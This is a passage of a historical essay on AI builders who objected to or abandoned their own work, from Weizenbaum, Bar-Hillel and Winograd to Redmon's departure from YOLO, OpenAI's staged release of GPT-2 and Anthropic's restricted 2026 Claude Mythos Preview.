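That discovery alone gives a person a reason to write better warnings, but it doesn't obviously lead to a book against one's own profession. When ben-Aaron asked Weizenbaum in 1985 when he had begun to worry about the social effects of his work, he talked about politics and didn't mention ELIZA. In the 1950s he had helped design the first computerised banking system in the United States, for the Bank of America. The hard part was getting a machine to handle crumpled cheques, and it never occurred to him that he might regret the consequences, because "it was just too much fun". He said the change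 came after about ten years at MIT, where he had arrived in 1963. He cited the Kennedy assassination, the civil rights movement, in which he took part, and the Vietnam War.

Weizenbaum's German background lay behind these reasons. He was born in Germany in 1923 and left with his family in 1936 to escape the Nazis. He told ben-Aaron that the behaviour of German academics under Hitler had weighed on him, and that he could not sit by while his own university behaved in the same way. The date he remembered is a little late, given what he had said at the RAND symposium, but his reasons are plausible and he gave them consistently.

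The comparison was personal for Weizenbaum because the military had funded his own work. The first page of the ELIZA paper credits the Defense Department's research agency, through a contract with the Office of Naval Research. The Office also funded Bar-Hillel and, decades later, Redmon. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* says Weizenbaum came to feel that his work at a Pentagon-funded department was out of step with his stated beliefs. By 1985 he was telling students to stop saying that computers were involved with "defense" and to say instead that they were involved with killing people.

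The last influence was Lewis Mumford, a historian and critic of technology nearly thirty years older than Weizenbaum. Only Weizenbaum's side of their correspondence survives, from 1972 onwards. He sent Mumford drafts, confessed that he was as frightened of the task as a layman would be of performing surgery, and credited him in the preface with the thought that it sometimes matters when a scientist says what humanists "have been shouting for ages". Mumford can't have caused the doubts, which Weizenbaum had already voiced in 1965, but he is probably the reason they became a book and why so much of it is about modern civilisation as a whole.

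ELIZA, then, seems to have been more an illustration of Weizenbaum's case against AI than the cause of it. The program gave him a vivid example of people trusting a machine too much, and the reputation it earned him made others listen. His years at MIT during the Vietnam War gave him a reason to think such trust was dangerous.

### What the book claims

The central claim of *Computer Power and Human Reason* is that people ought not to give some tasks to computers, whether or not computers can do them. This is a claim about what is right, so nobody can refute it by building a computer that does the task. Weizenbaum did not deny that AI was possible, as the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* points out. He wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might reach.

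Weizenbaum argued that people learn what they know by growing up among other people. A computer, however clever, would acquire its knowledge some other way, so its intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs. The Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason* highlights his distinction between deciding, which is computation that someone could program, and choosing, which takes judgment, as when a judge passes sentence. McCarthy had once asked what judges know that people could not tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question itself "a monstrous obscenity".

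Weizenbaum wasn't always so clear about whether his objections depended on what computers could do. In one often-quoted sentence, he wrote that because people do not now have any way of making computers wise, they ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom. The repeated "now" makes this a much weaker claim, since it would no longer apply once somebody found a way to make computers wise. His objection to the machine therapist is a better guide to what he meant, because he held it even on the assumption that the therapist worked.

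Weizenbaum also proposed limits on research in the book. He found it simply obscene to pursue projects that "represent an attack on life itself", such as wiring an animal's brain to a computer, or that put a machine in place of a relationship of respect, understanding and love. He wanted researchers to avoid, or at least think very hard before starting, projects where they could foresee irreversible side effects but not exactly what those would be. He thought they should drop such a project if it met no pressing need, or if people could meet that need in some other way. His example was automatic speech recognition.

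Weizenbaum's objections in particular cases rested on a broader attack on what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, the habit of admitting only arguments about means. He gave the example of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not feel that moral objection was enough, so they offered the military a technical alternative, scattering landmines widely.

Weizenbaum rejected the argument that the technology was coming anyway. In his book he called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", and in 1985 he told ben-Aaron that "if I don't do it, someone else will" would justify murder. This is a good reply to people who use the phrase as an excuse, but it doesn't settle whether a careful builder who drops out leaves the field to careless ones, a question Shane Legg later put to Yudkowsky.

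### The quarrel over motives and manner

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, titled his review "An Unreasonable Book". The *SIGART Newsletter*, a bulletin for AI researchers, published it in June 1976 with comments by Benjamin Kuipers, a doctoral student at MIT, and a reply by Weizenbaum. dblp's *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 58* lists the exchange at ten pages.

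Much of the response was about Weizenbaum himself. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) protested that McCarthy kept tracing the book's positions to a "new left" ideology and had warned outsiders that the book's real motive was a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT. Weizenbaum called the second suggestion "bizarre and absurd". Neither charge refutes the book's argument, since Weizenbaum could have had these motives and still been right about machine therapy.

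The quarrel got petty. The book quotes an internal memorandum without naming its author, and McCarthy pressed for the name. Weizenbaum answered that the author had given permission on condition of anonymity. After the reply, the surviving computer file has a note from McCarthy to Edward Fredkin. McCarthy identifies Fredkin as the author, says he remembers Fredkin telling him something different, and asks what Fredkin recalls.

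More sympathetic readers also disliked the book's tone. Kuipers thought it raised important concerns but buried them under harsh and sometimes shrill accusations. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, complained of backbiting and digressions, and noted that Wiener had raised the same concerns in less inflammatory books. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford who had worked on AI programs for chemistry, objected that Weizenbaum had bludgeoned colleagues with selected quotations from twenty years earlier. Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*, attributed this to enthusiasm more than malice.

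The critics were largely right on this point. Weizenbaum called the field's leaders the "artificial intelligentsia". In an essay published the year before the book, Weizenbaum (1975) wrote that no emperor had ever held authority as absolute as a programmer's over a program, and that it would be astonishing if so much power did not corrupt. The passage is fun to read, but a colleague who programs for a living could fairly take it as an insult and skip the rest.

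### Objections to the argument

McCarthy also listed what he took to be the book's main points, and got several wrong. He wrote that Weizenbaum thought computers could not reason as powerfully as people, but Weizenbaum had said in the book that their intelligence has no known limit. McCarthy also thought Weizenbaum wanted researchers to give up on any problem that twenty years of work had not solved. In fact, Weizenbaum had warned against arguing that something is impossible just because nobody yet knows how to do it. He answered both claims by citing pages from the book.

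McCarthy's best question was what objection there could be to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, while doing harm. He granted that a surgeon has to treat the patient as an object while cutting, but said nobody should ever encourage the patient to see himself as one, which he feared machine therapy "necessarily" does. He added that machine therapy would spread an idea of humanity that would do too much harm to human culture.

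The comparison with lobotomy shows that relieving symptoms isn't everything. The word "necessarily" is harder to defend. Researchers could ask patients how they see themselves after talking to a program, but Weizenbaum offered no such evidence. If most patients felt no more like objects than before, his only remaining argument would be the harm to culture, which is much harder to show.

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the most careful of the replies. He began by setting out the argument more tidily than Weizenbaum had:

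1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan disputed the first premise. He argued that people should sometimes be treated as anonymous units, as in voting. The argument therefore depends heavily on when such treatment is dehumanising, which the book doesn't explain.

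Weizenbaum's own earlier argument weakens the second premise. In 1967 he had argued that people can't fully understand each other either, and that the understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose. If so, a lack of full understanding can't by itself rule out computers, because it would also rule out judges and psychiatrists. Weizenbaum must also claim that the things a computer fails to understand are the ones that matter in a courtroom or a clinic. Lederberg thought this was the persuasive part of the book. He agreed that compassion and judgment require the lifelong experience of having been human, "of having shared love", and he thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would ever get that experience.

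Buchanan also had a practical response to Weizenbaum's worry that managers and physicians hide behind programs nobody understands. He suggested giving programs to people who understand the basis of each decision and are willing to overrule it, and writing programs that can explain their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. This suited the rule-based systems he was building at Stanford, which could list the rules they had used. His proposal is a good answer to the danger of blind trust, and Weizenbaum could have accepted most of it. But it doesn't address Weizenbaum's central claim, because a program could explain a prison sentence well and still be the wrong thing to pass it.

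Of Weizenbaum's arguments, his proposed limits on research stood up least well to criticism. Buchanan pointed out that almost anything interesting enough to use in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects, including research on energy and transport. This is a little unfair because it ignores Weizenbaum's condition about pressing human needs, but people would still disagree about which needs are pressing. Lederberg used speech recognition to show how hard the condition would be to apply. He conceded that it might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but it might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. Both have since happened. Lederberg did not share Weizenbaum's confidence that anyone could tell in advance which inventions would be dangerous.

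Buchanan was most distressed by a passage in which Weizenbaum asks why scientists who halt a dangerous line of research should have to explain themselves. If scientists don't give reasons, Buchanan asked, how can the public or its representatives make an informed decision? Weizenbaum fell back on the idea that each researcher should listen to an inner voice. But nobody knows what another person's conscience tells him, Buchanan wrote, so "we do not necessarily feel safer knowing it has been consulted". This seems to me the most damaging objection anyone made in 1976, and Weizenbaum's own conduct supports it. He spent five pages giving McCarthy reasons, and insisted that people should discuss dangerous views rather than suppress them.

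Weizenbaum feared that people who think of human beings as machines will end up treating them that way, and he had Nazi Germany in mind. Lederberg answered that the most savage tyrannies he could find, including Nazism, believed that life contains some special force and that one people had more than its share of it. He also thought it was a mistake to declare the brain beyond understanding, because a similar belief about heredity had delayed the discovery of how DNA works.

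Weizenbaum left most of this unanswered. That autumn Buchanan was collecting the three Stanford reviews into a memo and invited him to comment. Weizenbaum (1976) wrote back that he would keep his reply to McCarthy, who seemed disinclined to correct anything. He withdrew his reply to Lederberg because he believed Lederberg had revised the review in response to it. Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book reviews*, told Buchanan the same day, "You know I changed ONE sentence." Weizenbaum did not "feel compelled by anger" to respond to Buchanan's own review. He found it deep enough to deserve a careful answer but feared he wouldn't have time to write one.

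The Computer History Museum's *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical reports* dates the memo to November 1976. Lederberg had written his review for the *New York Times Book Review*, which accepted it, but he noted in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that, as far as he knew, it had not been printed. The wider public therefore missed one of the more thoughtful replies.

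### What it cost him at MIT

Weizenbaum kept his job but lost his standing among the people he worked with. He had tenure, and in 1985 he still belonged to MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, but *Judging Computation* records that he described being treated as a "heretic" in AI research.

The rejection was less complete in private. Before the book came out, he told Mumford that the AI graduate students who had read the manuscript agreed that its questions belonged on the agenda. In March 1976 he reported that many colleagues had thanked him and shared his concerns, but not publicly. He was pleased to have encouraged them but sad that they kept quiet. Two years later his letters were much gloomier. The world seemed to him to be getting worse exponentially, while his own efforts could increase "only linearly".

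Some of Weizenbaum's breaks were with old allies, and the friendships did not recover. In 1963 he had thanked Edward Feigenbaum and Colby, among others, for help with SLIP. Twenty years later Feigenbaum and McCorduck published an enthusiastic book about a coming generation of intelligent computers. In a letter to The New York Review of Books (1983), Weizenbaum called one of their central statements "nonsense" and said that the book's faults were perhaps "simply indefensible".

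In 1985, ben-Aaron asked Weizenbaum whether the young computer scientists coming out of MIT shared his concerns. He said he had very little way of knowing. He thought they didn't, because computers would be developing more slowly if they did, but he hoped he was wrong.

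## Which pioneers abandoned their methods because they thought they could not work?

Weizenbaum objected to some uses of computers even if they worked. Other early builders complained that their own methods did not work and, as far as they could see, never would.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on machine translation at the time of his 1952 conference on the subject. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about $3 million a year. After visiting almost every large research centre in the United States that autumn, Bar-Hillel (1960) wrote in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

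Bar-Hillel (1953), in *Machine Translation*, ruled out fully automatic, high-quality translation for the near future. But Bar-Hillel (1962), in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, admitted that he had once hoped authors might unintentionally leave enough formal clues in their sentences for a program to translate them without understanding them. By 1960 he had given up this hope and concluded that such translation would never be possible.

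### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, came to believe that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. He argued this with a short example: "Little John was looking for his toy box. Finally he found it ..." A reader understands that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could use that kind of knowledge to choose the right meaning.

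In Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen," "pen" could mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. English speakers choose the playpen without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel explained that they know roughly how big these things are, so they know a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. The grammar is the same either way, and no dictionary lists the relative sizes of boxes and pens.

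A program could instead look for related words nearby. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started most American research on the subject, had argued that a word's meaning becomes unambiguous if one can see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for an intelligent reader. His example was a program that translates "pen" as the French *plume* whenever an inkstand is mentioned. It translates "pen" correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" but incorrectly in "The inkstand was in the pen."

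Bar-Hillel's colleagues always first suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make the right inference at the right time.

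Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But he thought his colleagues were misjudging how much work remained. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible translations, and a program settles everything except four words with three possible meanings each. That leaves 3⁴ = 81 translations, so the program seems to have done more than 99 percent of the job, but the four words remain because they are the hard ones to settle.

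He also warned against programs that always pick the likeliest meaning. Their output would read smoothly but sometimes be wrong, with nothing to alert the reader. He preferred a machine that printed several alternatives for a human editor to choose from.

### What it did to the funding

In 1964 the American agencies funding machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge its prospects. Two of the committee's members, Anthony Oettinger and David Hays, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. Oettinger (1963) had already endorsed the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's "acid critique". This is the clearest link between Bar-Hillel's argument and the committee, but Hutchins (2001) adds in *Machine translation over fifty years* that the argument carried much weight in the field generally.

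The committee's own case was mostly about quality and cost. ALPAC (1966) reported that people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than people reading human translations, and understood 29 percent less. Edited translations from the Air Force's system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for a human translator on contract.

Bar-Hillel's practical proposal, that machines print alternative translations for an editor to choose from, also did badly, at least at first. One printed sample of roughly this kind of output reads "there is/there are/is/eat basis to hope". (The Russian word for "there is" also means "to eat".) The committee found in a trial that editing took as long as translating from scratch. In 1960 Bar-Hillel had thought that commercial centres combining machines and editors had a serious chance, but Bar-Hillel (1962) conceded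 in *The Future of Machine Translation* that no such combination was yet economical.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but that people can exaggerate its effect. The projects at Washington and Michigan had closed in 1962, Georgetown had received no funding after 1963, and work at Texas continued until 1975. Bar-Hillel probably helped make pessimism respectable, and the poor translations added to it.

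ALPAC also printed the views of Victor Yngve, who had taken over Bar-Hillel's work at MIT in 1953. Yngve agreed that machine translation was useless without editing, and he thought that good translation would require a machine to understand the text. He was still convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but wrote that it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the necessary knowledge.

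### Which premise failed

Yngve was right. Current language models interpret the "pen" in the sentence about Little John's box as a playpen, but the sentence is so famous that it was certainly in their training data, so wider tests are better evidence. *Inspicio* (2026) summarises work from 2025 in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, came close to specialised systems at choosing word senses but still trailed expert humans. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that the bottleneck is now the labels, the answers that people have marked as correct. In translation itself, *REBEAL* (2026) draws on errors that human raters marked in human and machine translations, and concludes that the human versions are no longer the best.

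Most of these models descend from the transformer, a kind of neural network that eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in 2017 and tested mainly on translation. A transformer starts with the same list of numbers for every use of "pen". In each layer it adds information from the rest of the passage:

new numbers for "pen" = old numbers + (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ)

Here each v is information drawn from one word, and each a is a weight that the network calculates by comparing that word with "pen". Another step transforms the result. Because the network also encodes word order, the two inkstand sentences produce different numbers. After many layers, the numbers for "pen" in a story about a toy box are quite different from those in a story about a letter. Training rewards good predictions, and a network predicts sentences about boxes and playpens better if it has learned roughly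 what fits inside what.

Bar-Hillel was therefore right that good translation takes knowledge of the world. Weaver was also right that the surrounding words can settle a word's meaning, provided the machine has learned enough beforehand. But people did not have to write that knowledge down, as had been assumed.

Bar-Hillel had seen the way around this premise. In 1953 he wrote that full automation would require storage for "trillions of bits", programs that learn, or both. His storage estimate was about right for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, whose 175 billion weights take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. In 1960 he still thought that only machines that learn could translate consistently well. Then he spent two years reading about artificial intelligence and ruled out learning too.

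Bar-Hillel's reasons were fair descriptions of the machines of 1962. Samuel's checkers program, for example, never had to discover the rules of the game. Bar-Hillel called "induction" of grammar from large amounts of text "nothing but a magic word". Children do learn grammar from a few hundred thousand utterances, but he argued that evolution had prepared their brains for it, and nobody knew how to prepare a computer in the same way. He may still be right about that, since language models need far more text than any child hears, but he did not consider that a machine might be given that much text.

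Experts continued to share Bar-Hillel's premise for a long time. Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, agreed that a complete database of world knowledge was unattainable, but defended building incomplete ones by hand. He recognized that if statistical methods succeeded, they might displace hand-written translation systems, just as simpler chess programs were beating those built on human strategy. But he expected statistical methods to fail because language is open-ended.

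### Winograd and the toy blocks

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU used knowledge of its world to resolve ambiguity. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean to put a pyramid that is on a block into the box, or to put the pyramid onto a block that is already in the box. SHRDLU checked whether a blue pyramid was standing on a block. If so, it took the first reading, and otherwise it tried the second.

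The program could do this because Winograd had given it the colour, shape, size and position of every object on a simulated table. It turned each command into a small program with goals. To pick up a block with something on top, it first found a free space and moved the obstacle there. It recorded these goals, so when the user asked why it had moved the obstacle, it could answer that it did so to clear the block.

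The methods in Winograd's program did not extend far beyond its table of blocks. In the blocks world, each word has essentially one meaning, and every relevant fact is already in the machine. Winograd told the historian Arthur Norberg in 1991 that he had worked through the famous sample dialogue line by line, and that nobody had tried to make the program good enough for a stranger to use. In the mid-1970s, he and Daniel Bobrow designed KRL, a language for representing everyday knowledge more generally. KRL grew complicated but did not lead to a program that could talk about ordinary life.

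By then Winograd, who had joined Stanford in 1973, was talking to Dreyfus, who taught at Berkeley. Fernando Flores came to Stanford a few years later. He had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile and had spent three years in prison after the 1973 coup. Flores introduced Winograd to the work of the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, and both Flores and Dreyfus encouraged Winograd to take Martin Heidegger seriously.

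In Heidegger's best-known example, a carpenter using a hammer thinks of it as an object with a weight and a shape only when something goes wrong. A program like SHRDLU has only objects and their properties, so it lacks the skilled, unreflective activity that Heidegger thought came first. Maturana, who had studied vision in frogs, reached a similar view from biology. He argued that a long history of interaction changes the structure of an animal's nervous system until the animal's behaviour fits its surroundings. In his view, the nervous system does not work by building a picture of the world, and the "picture" is something an observer adds.

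*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) applied these ideas to language. In one example, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. A better definition of "water" wouldn't help, because someone worried about damp in the refrigerator would want a different answer. Winograd and Flores concluded that what a word means depends on the concerns of the people talking, and that nobody can list all these concerns in advance. A programmer has to choose what to represent, and the program cannot take anything else into account. They also argued that people take on commitments when they speak, as they do when they make a promise, and that a computer cannot be responsible for keeping a commitment.

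Bar-Hillel had thought there were too many facts to write down. Winograd and Flores made the more radical claim that understanding does not consist of facts.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed four reviews of the book in 1987, with a reply by Winograd and Flores. William Clancey, who had built medical teaching programs at Stanford, called his review a "favorable interpretation" and later developed similar ideas. The book got a friendlier reception than Weizenbaum had ten years earlier, perhaps because it offered AI researchers something else to build.

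Terry Winograd's argument is strong against knowledge that programmers write by hand. It is much weaker against networks that learn, because nobody defines "water" for them in advance. Current models can usually explain why "yes, in the cells of the eggplant" is a bad answer to someone asking whether there is water in the refrigerator. His point that computers cannot make commitments has lasted better. If a chatbot promises a refund, people still expect the company to pay it.

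Winograd concluded that talking is often a poor way to use a machine. *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* quotes him as saying that communication in language depends on "the real intelligence on the part of the listener", and he thought other ways of communicating with a computer could be more effective. He moved to human-computer interaction, the study of how to design computers around the people using them. His first large attempt, with Flores, was The Coordinator, office software that had people label their messages as requests, promises and so on. Some users found this bossy. He later taught design at Stanford and advised both founders of Google, according to his oral history, *Terry Winograd*. In 2017, the strategy+business profile *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* described him as enthusiastic about a student's app for smart glasses that reads faces to help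 autistic children recognise emotions during conversations.

He also helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the early 1980s and was its president later in the decade. The group opposed Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, partly because nobody could test its software under the conditions of a nuclear attack. This too was an argument about what computers could not do reliably, although here being wrong would have meant war.

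### McDermott and the loaded gun

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, helped develop the logic that many researchers hoped would give machines common sense. They planned to write down everyday knowledge as axioms and let programs deduce the rest. McDermott and Steve Hanks tested the logic on a simple story in which a person is alive, and somebody loads a gun, waits a moment and fires.

The logic needed a rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and it selected accounts with as few exceptions as possible. In the obvious account, the gun stays loaded and the person dies, and the one exception is that the person stops being alive. In another account, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. That is also one exception, so the logic could not select the first account over the second.

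Other researchers found ways to repair this example within a few years. McDermott's "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) went further and argued that the whole project had made little progress because its main assumption, that a large part of thinking is deduction, was false. Deduction covers only conclusions that the evidence guarantees, which excludes those of a doctor making a diagnosis or a driver guessing why a car won't start. McDermott stayed in AI and gave up only the idea that logic could be its foundation. His judgement has held up well, since the systems that now show the most common sense learned it from data.

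### Jones and the successful method

Llion Jones has turned away from transformers, though they plainly work. He and seven others wrote the transformer paper, and he later co-founded the company Sakana AI in Tokyo. At a TED AI conference in San Francisco in October 2025, he said he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and would spend much less of his time on them.

Jones complained mainly about the direction of research. He said money and competition had pushed nearly everyone into small variations on one design, and he compared this to the years before 2017, when researchers kept adjusting an older kind of network that the transformer soon made obsolete. He recalled that the transformer had come from people talking over lunch, with no manager demanding results. He worried that the next equally important idea was going unexplored.

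Jones expected transformers to remain useful and did not set a limit on what they can do, unlike Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, who argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. His case is therefore only a partial technical repudiation. Later progress in transformers can't easily refute his modest claim, because they could keep improving for years while something better remains untried.

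### What builders know about "never"

Bar-Hillel, Winograd and McDermott were largely right about the programs they knew best. Hand-written rules did not lead to good general translation or conversation. The three men's explanations of why are still worth reading because they give detail that an outsider would have struggled to supply.

A claim that something can never work also covers methods nobody has invented yet, and experience building the old ones helps much less in judging those. Bar-Hillel had spent a decade on rule-based translation, but he judged learning machines from the literature, after a few years in which they had achieved little. Yngve had seen the same failures from the same laboratory and declined to guess a date. Bar-Hillel's best forecast was from 1953, when he said what full automation would require and left open whether anyone would achieve it.

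## What happens when builders stop, withhold or withdraw their work?

Bar-Hillel, Winograd and McDermott thought their methods didn't work, so they had no reason to keep them from anyone. A builder who objects to something that works has a harder problem, because other people want to use it. The builder can stop developing it, withhold the results, or try to withdraw what is already public. The usual objection is that someone else will build it anyway, and since 2019 there have been enough cases to check whether that happens.

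### Redmon stops

YOLO became popular because it was fast. Earlier detectors such as R-CNN picked out about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain something and ran a classifier on each, which took more than 40 seconds per picture. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, replaced all this with one pass through one neural network. The network divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid, and the cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for finding it. Each cell predicts two boxes, with a position, a size and a confidence for each, and gives a probability for each of 20 kinds of object. The program then scores every box:

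score for "dog" = probability of a dog, if there is an object × confidence in the box

If the probability is 0.9 and the confidence is 0.8, the score is 0.72, and the program keeps the boxes that score above a threshold. The program produces all 98 boxes at once, so the first version could handle 45 pictures a second. It did badly on flocks of birds, because each cell predicts only two boxes and one kind of object.

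Redmon and his colleagues put the code and several trained models online for anyone to use. By the third version, in 2018, he was uneasy about who was using them. He and Farhadi told readers of their report where to download the new code, but among the jokes at the end they also wrote that "computer vision is already being put to questionable use". They added that researchers had a responsibility at least to consider the harm and look for ways to reduce it.

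In February 2020, during a Twitter discussion about a new conference requirement, Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision (CV) research. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had told authors that month to add a section to their papers on the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) recounts the discussion. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, suggested that the new section might make some authors reconsider submitting. Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should hold back for this reason. Redmon offered his own case in a tweet on 20 February, which The Decoder reprints: "I stopped doing CV research because I saw the impact my work was having." He meant the military uses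 and the loss of privacy.

Grosse replied that predicting the effects of AI is difficult and that specialists should do it. Redmon called this "a really bad argument". Grosse was right that vision researchers have no training in forecasting. The 2015 paper listed self-driving cars, helpful robots and devices that describe a scene to their users as future uses, but not surveillance. But Redmon's objection didn't depend on a forecast, because by 2018 he was describing uses he believed were already under way.

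Other researchers thought Redmon had chosen the wrong remedy. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, said he could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness, and others suggested that he confine himself to something like medical imaging. He has since done something like both, through environmental work at Ai2 and a talk in April 2026 at AI for Peace, a workshop in Rio de Janeiro. A paper at the same workshop, *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), examined the part AI researchers play in developing weapons.

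Other researchers continued developing YOLO without Redmon. In April 2020, two months after his tweet, Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao (2020) presented a fourth version in *YOLOv4*. They had almost certainly begun work before his announcement. They built it on Darknet, the software Redmon had written for YOLO, and kept the part of version 3 that draws the boxes. By their figures, it was 10 percent more accurate and 12 percent faster than his last version, and anyone could train it on a single ordinary graphics card. Import AI (2020), a newsletter on AI research, attributed YOLO's popularity to its speed, good documentation and open code. The documentation and open code also made Redmon easy to replace.

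The company Ultralytics released YOLO26 in January 2026 and has since announced YOLO27. *YOLOE-26* (2026) calls the YOLO family the de facto standard for real-time detection on limited hardware. Small objects remain a weakness, and both farmers and armies want better accuracy in detecting them from drones. According to *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026), even the best general detectors struggle to exceed 30 percent on a strict accuracy measure for small objects in drone images.

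Redmon's departure did not stop YOLO, but there is little sign that he meant it to. He left the code online, and his website still lists him as the maintainer of Darknet. He told his critics that facial recognition had more downside than upside, and that nobody would develop it if enough researchers took the risks seriously. (*Code No Evil* applies his phrase "almost no upside and enormous downside risk" to computer vision as a whole, but Synced's account links the idea to facial recognition, which fits better with his hopes for counting zebras.) One man's departure can't test his claim about what many researchers could do together. Leaving did end his own part in the work, which was also most of what Wiener's refusal achieved in 1947.

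### GPT-2 and the nine months

OpenAI restricted GPT-2 before anyone outside the company had a copy. In February 2019 it released a small version with 124 million weights, about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, lists the misuses that worried the company: fake news, impersonation in email, and automated abuse on social media.

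OpenAI hoped that withholding GPT-2 would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It did not expect to keep such models from the public for good. Releasing a model in stages also makes each version a test of the next. If people had started using the 355-million-parameter version for fraud, OpenAI could have kept back the larger ones. But a small model may write too badly to be worth misusing, in which case the absence of misuse is weak evidence about a model that writes well.

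Many researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model was hype. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce its results. Her second complaint was stronger, because nobody outside OpenAI could check how dangerous the full model was without having it. It is hard to know whether OpenAI also wanted the attention, but wanting it would not rule out real worry about the model.

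OpenAI had published a description of the method, so other people could try to repeat it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size in mid-2019 and said he would release it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to. He didn't think this model was very dangerous, but he wanted researchers to get used to respecting one another's caution before a more dangerous model appeared. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, released their own replica. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and argued that holding it back would achieve little, since so many others could do the same.

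OpenAI's restriction lasted about six months in practice, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model less than three months later. By then the company had found only "minimal evidence of misuse". That could mean that the critics were right and GPT-2 was never much of a threat, that the delay worked, or that people were misusing the model and nobody noticed. The nine months produced no evidence to show which explanation is right.

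They did make staged release a habit. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists it as a standard option that some experts still recommended, despite the argument over GPT-2. The paper also records a case where it failed. In 2022 the company Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. That left little time for serious research on the model's social effects, which generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

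### Two decisions in 2026

By 2026 companies were withholding far more capable models. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws. It published a 244-page account of the model but did not put the model on sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never done this before. In one test the model wrote an attack on a web browser that chained four separate flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything similar. On his weblog, the programmer Willison quotes Anthropic's expectation that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

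This was also an attempt to buy time, but for a definite purpose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. In June the company invited about 150 more organisations to join. It is much harder to call this hype than it was with GPT-2, because engineers can inspect each flaw.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic reported that the slow part was now checking the flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers, and fixing them. The restriction succeeds only if the fixes arrive before other people's models can find the same flaws, so the number of fixes is the figure to watch. In October Anthropic moved to three levels of access for vetted security professionals, with looser blocks on dangerous requests than ordinary customers get. That makes the restriction less of a temporary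 delay, since the company can keep deciding who may use a model and for what.

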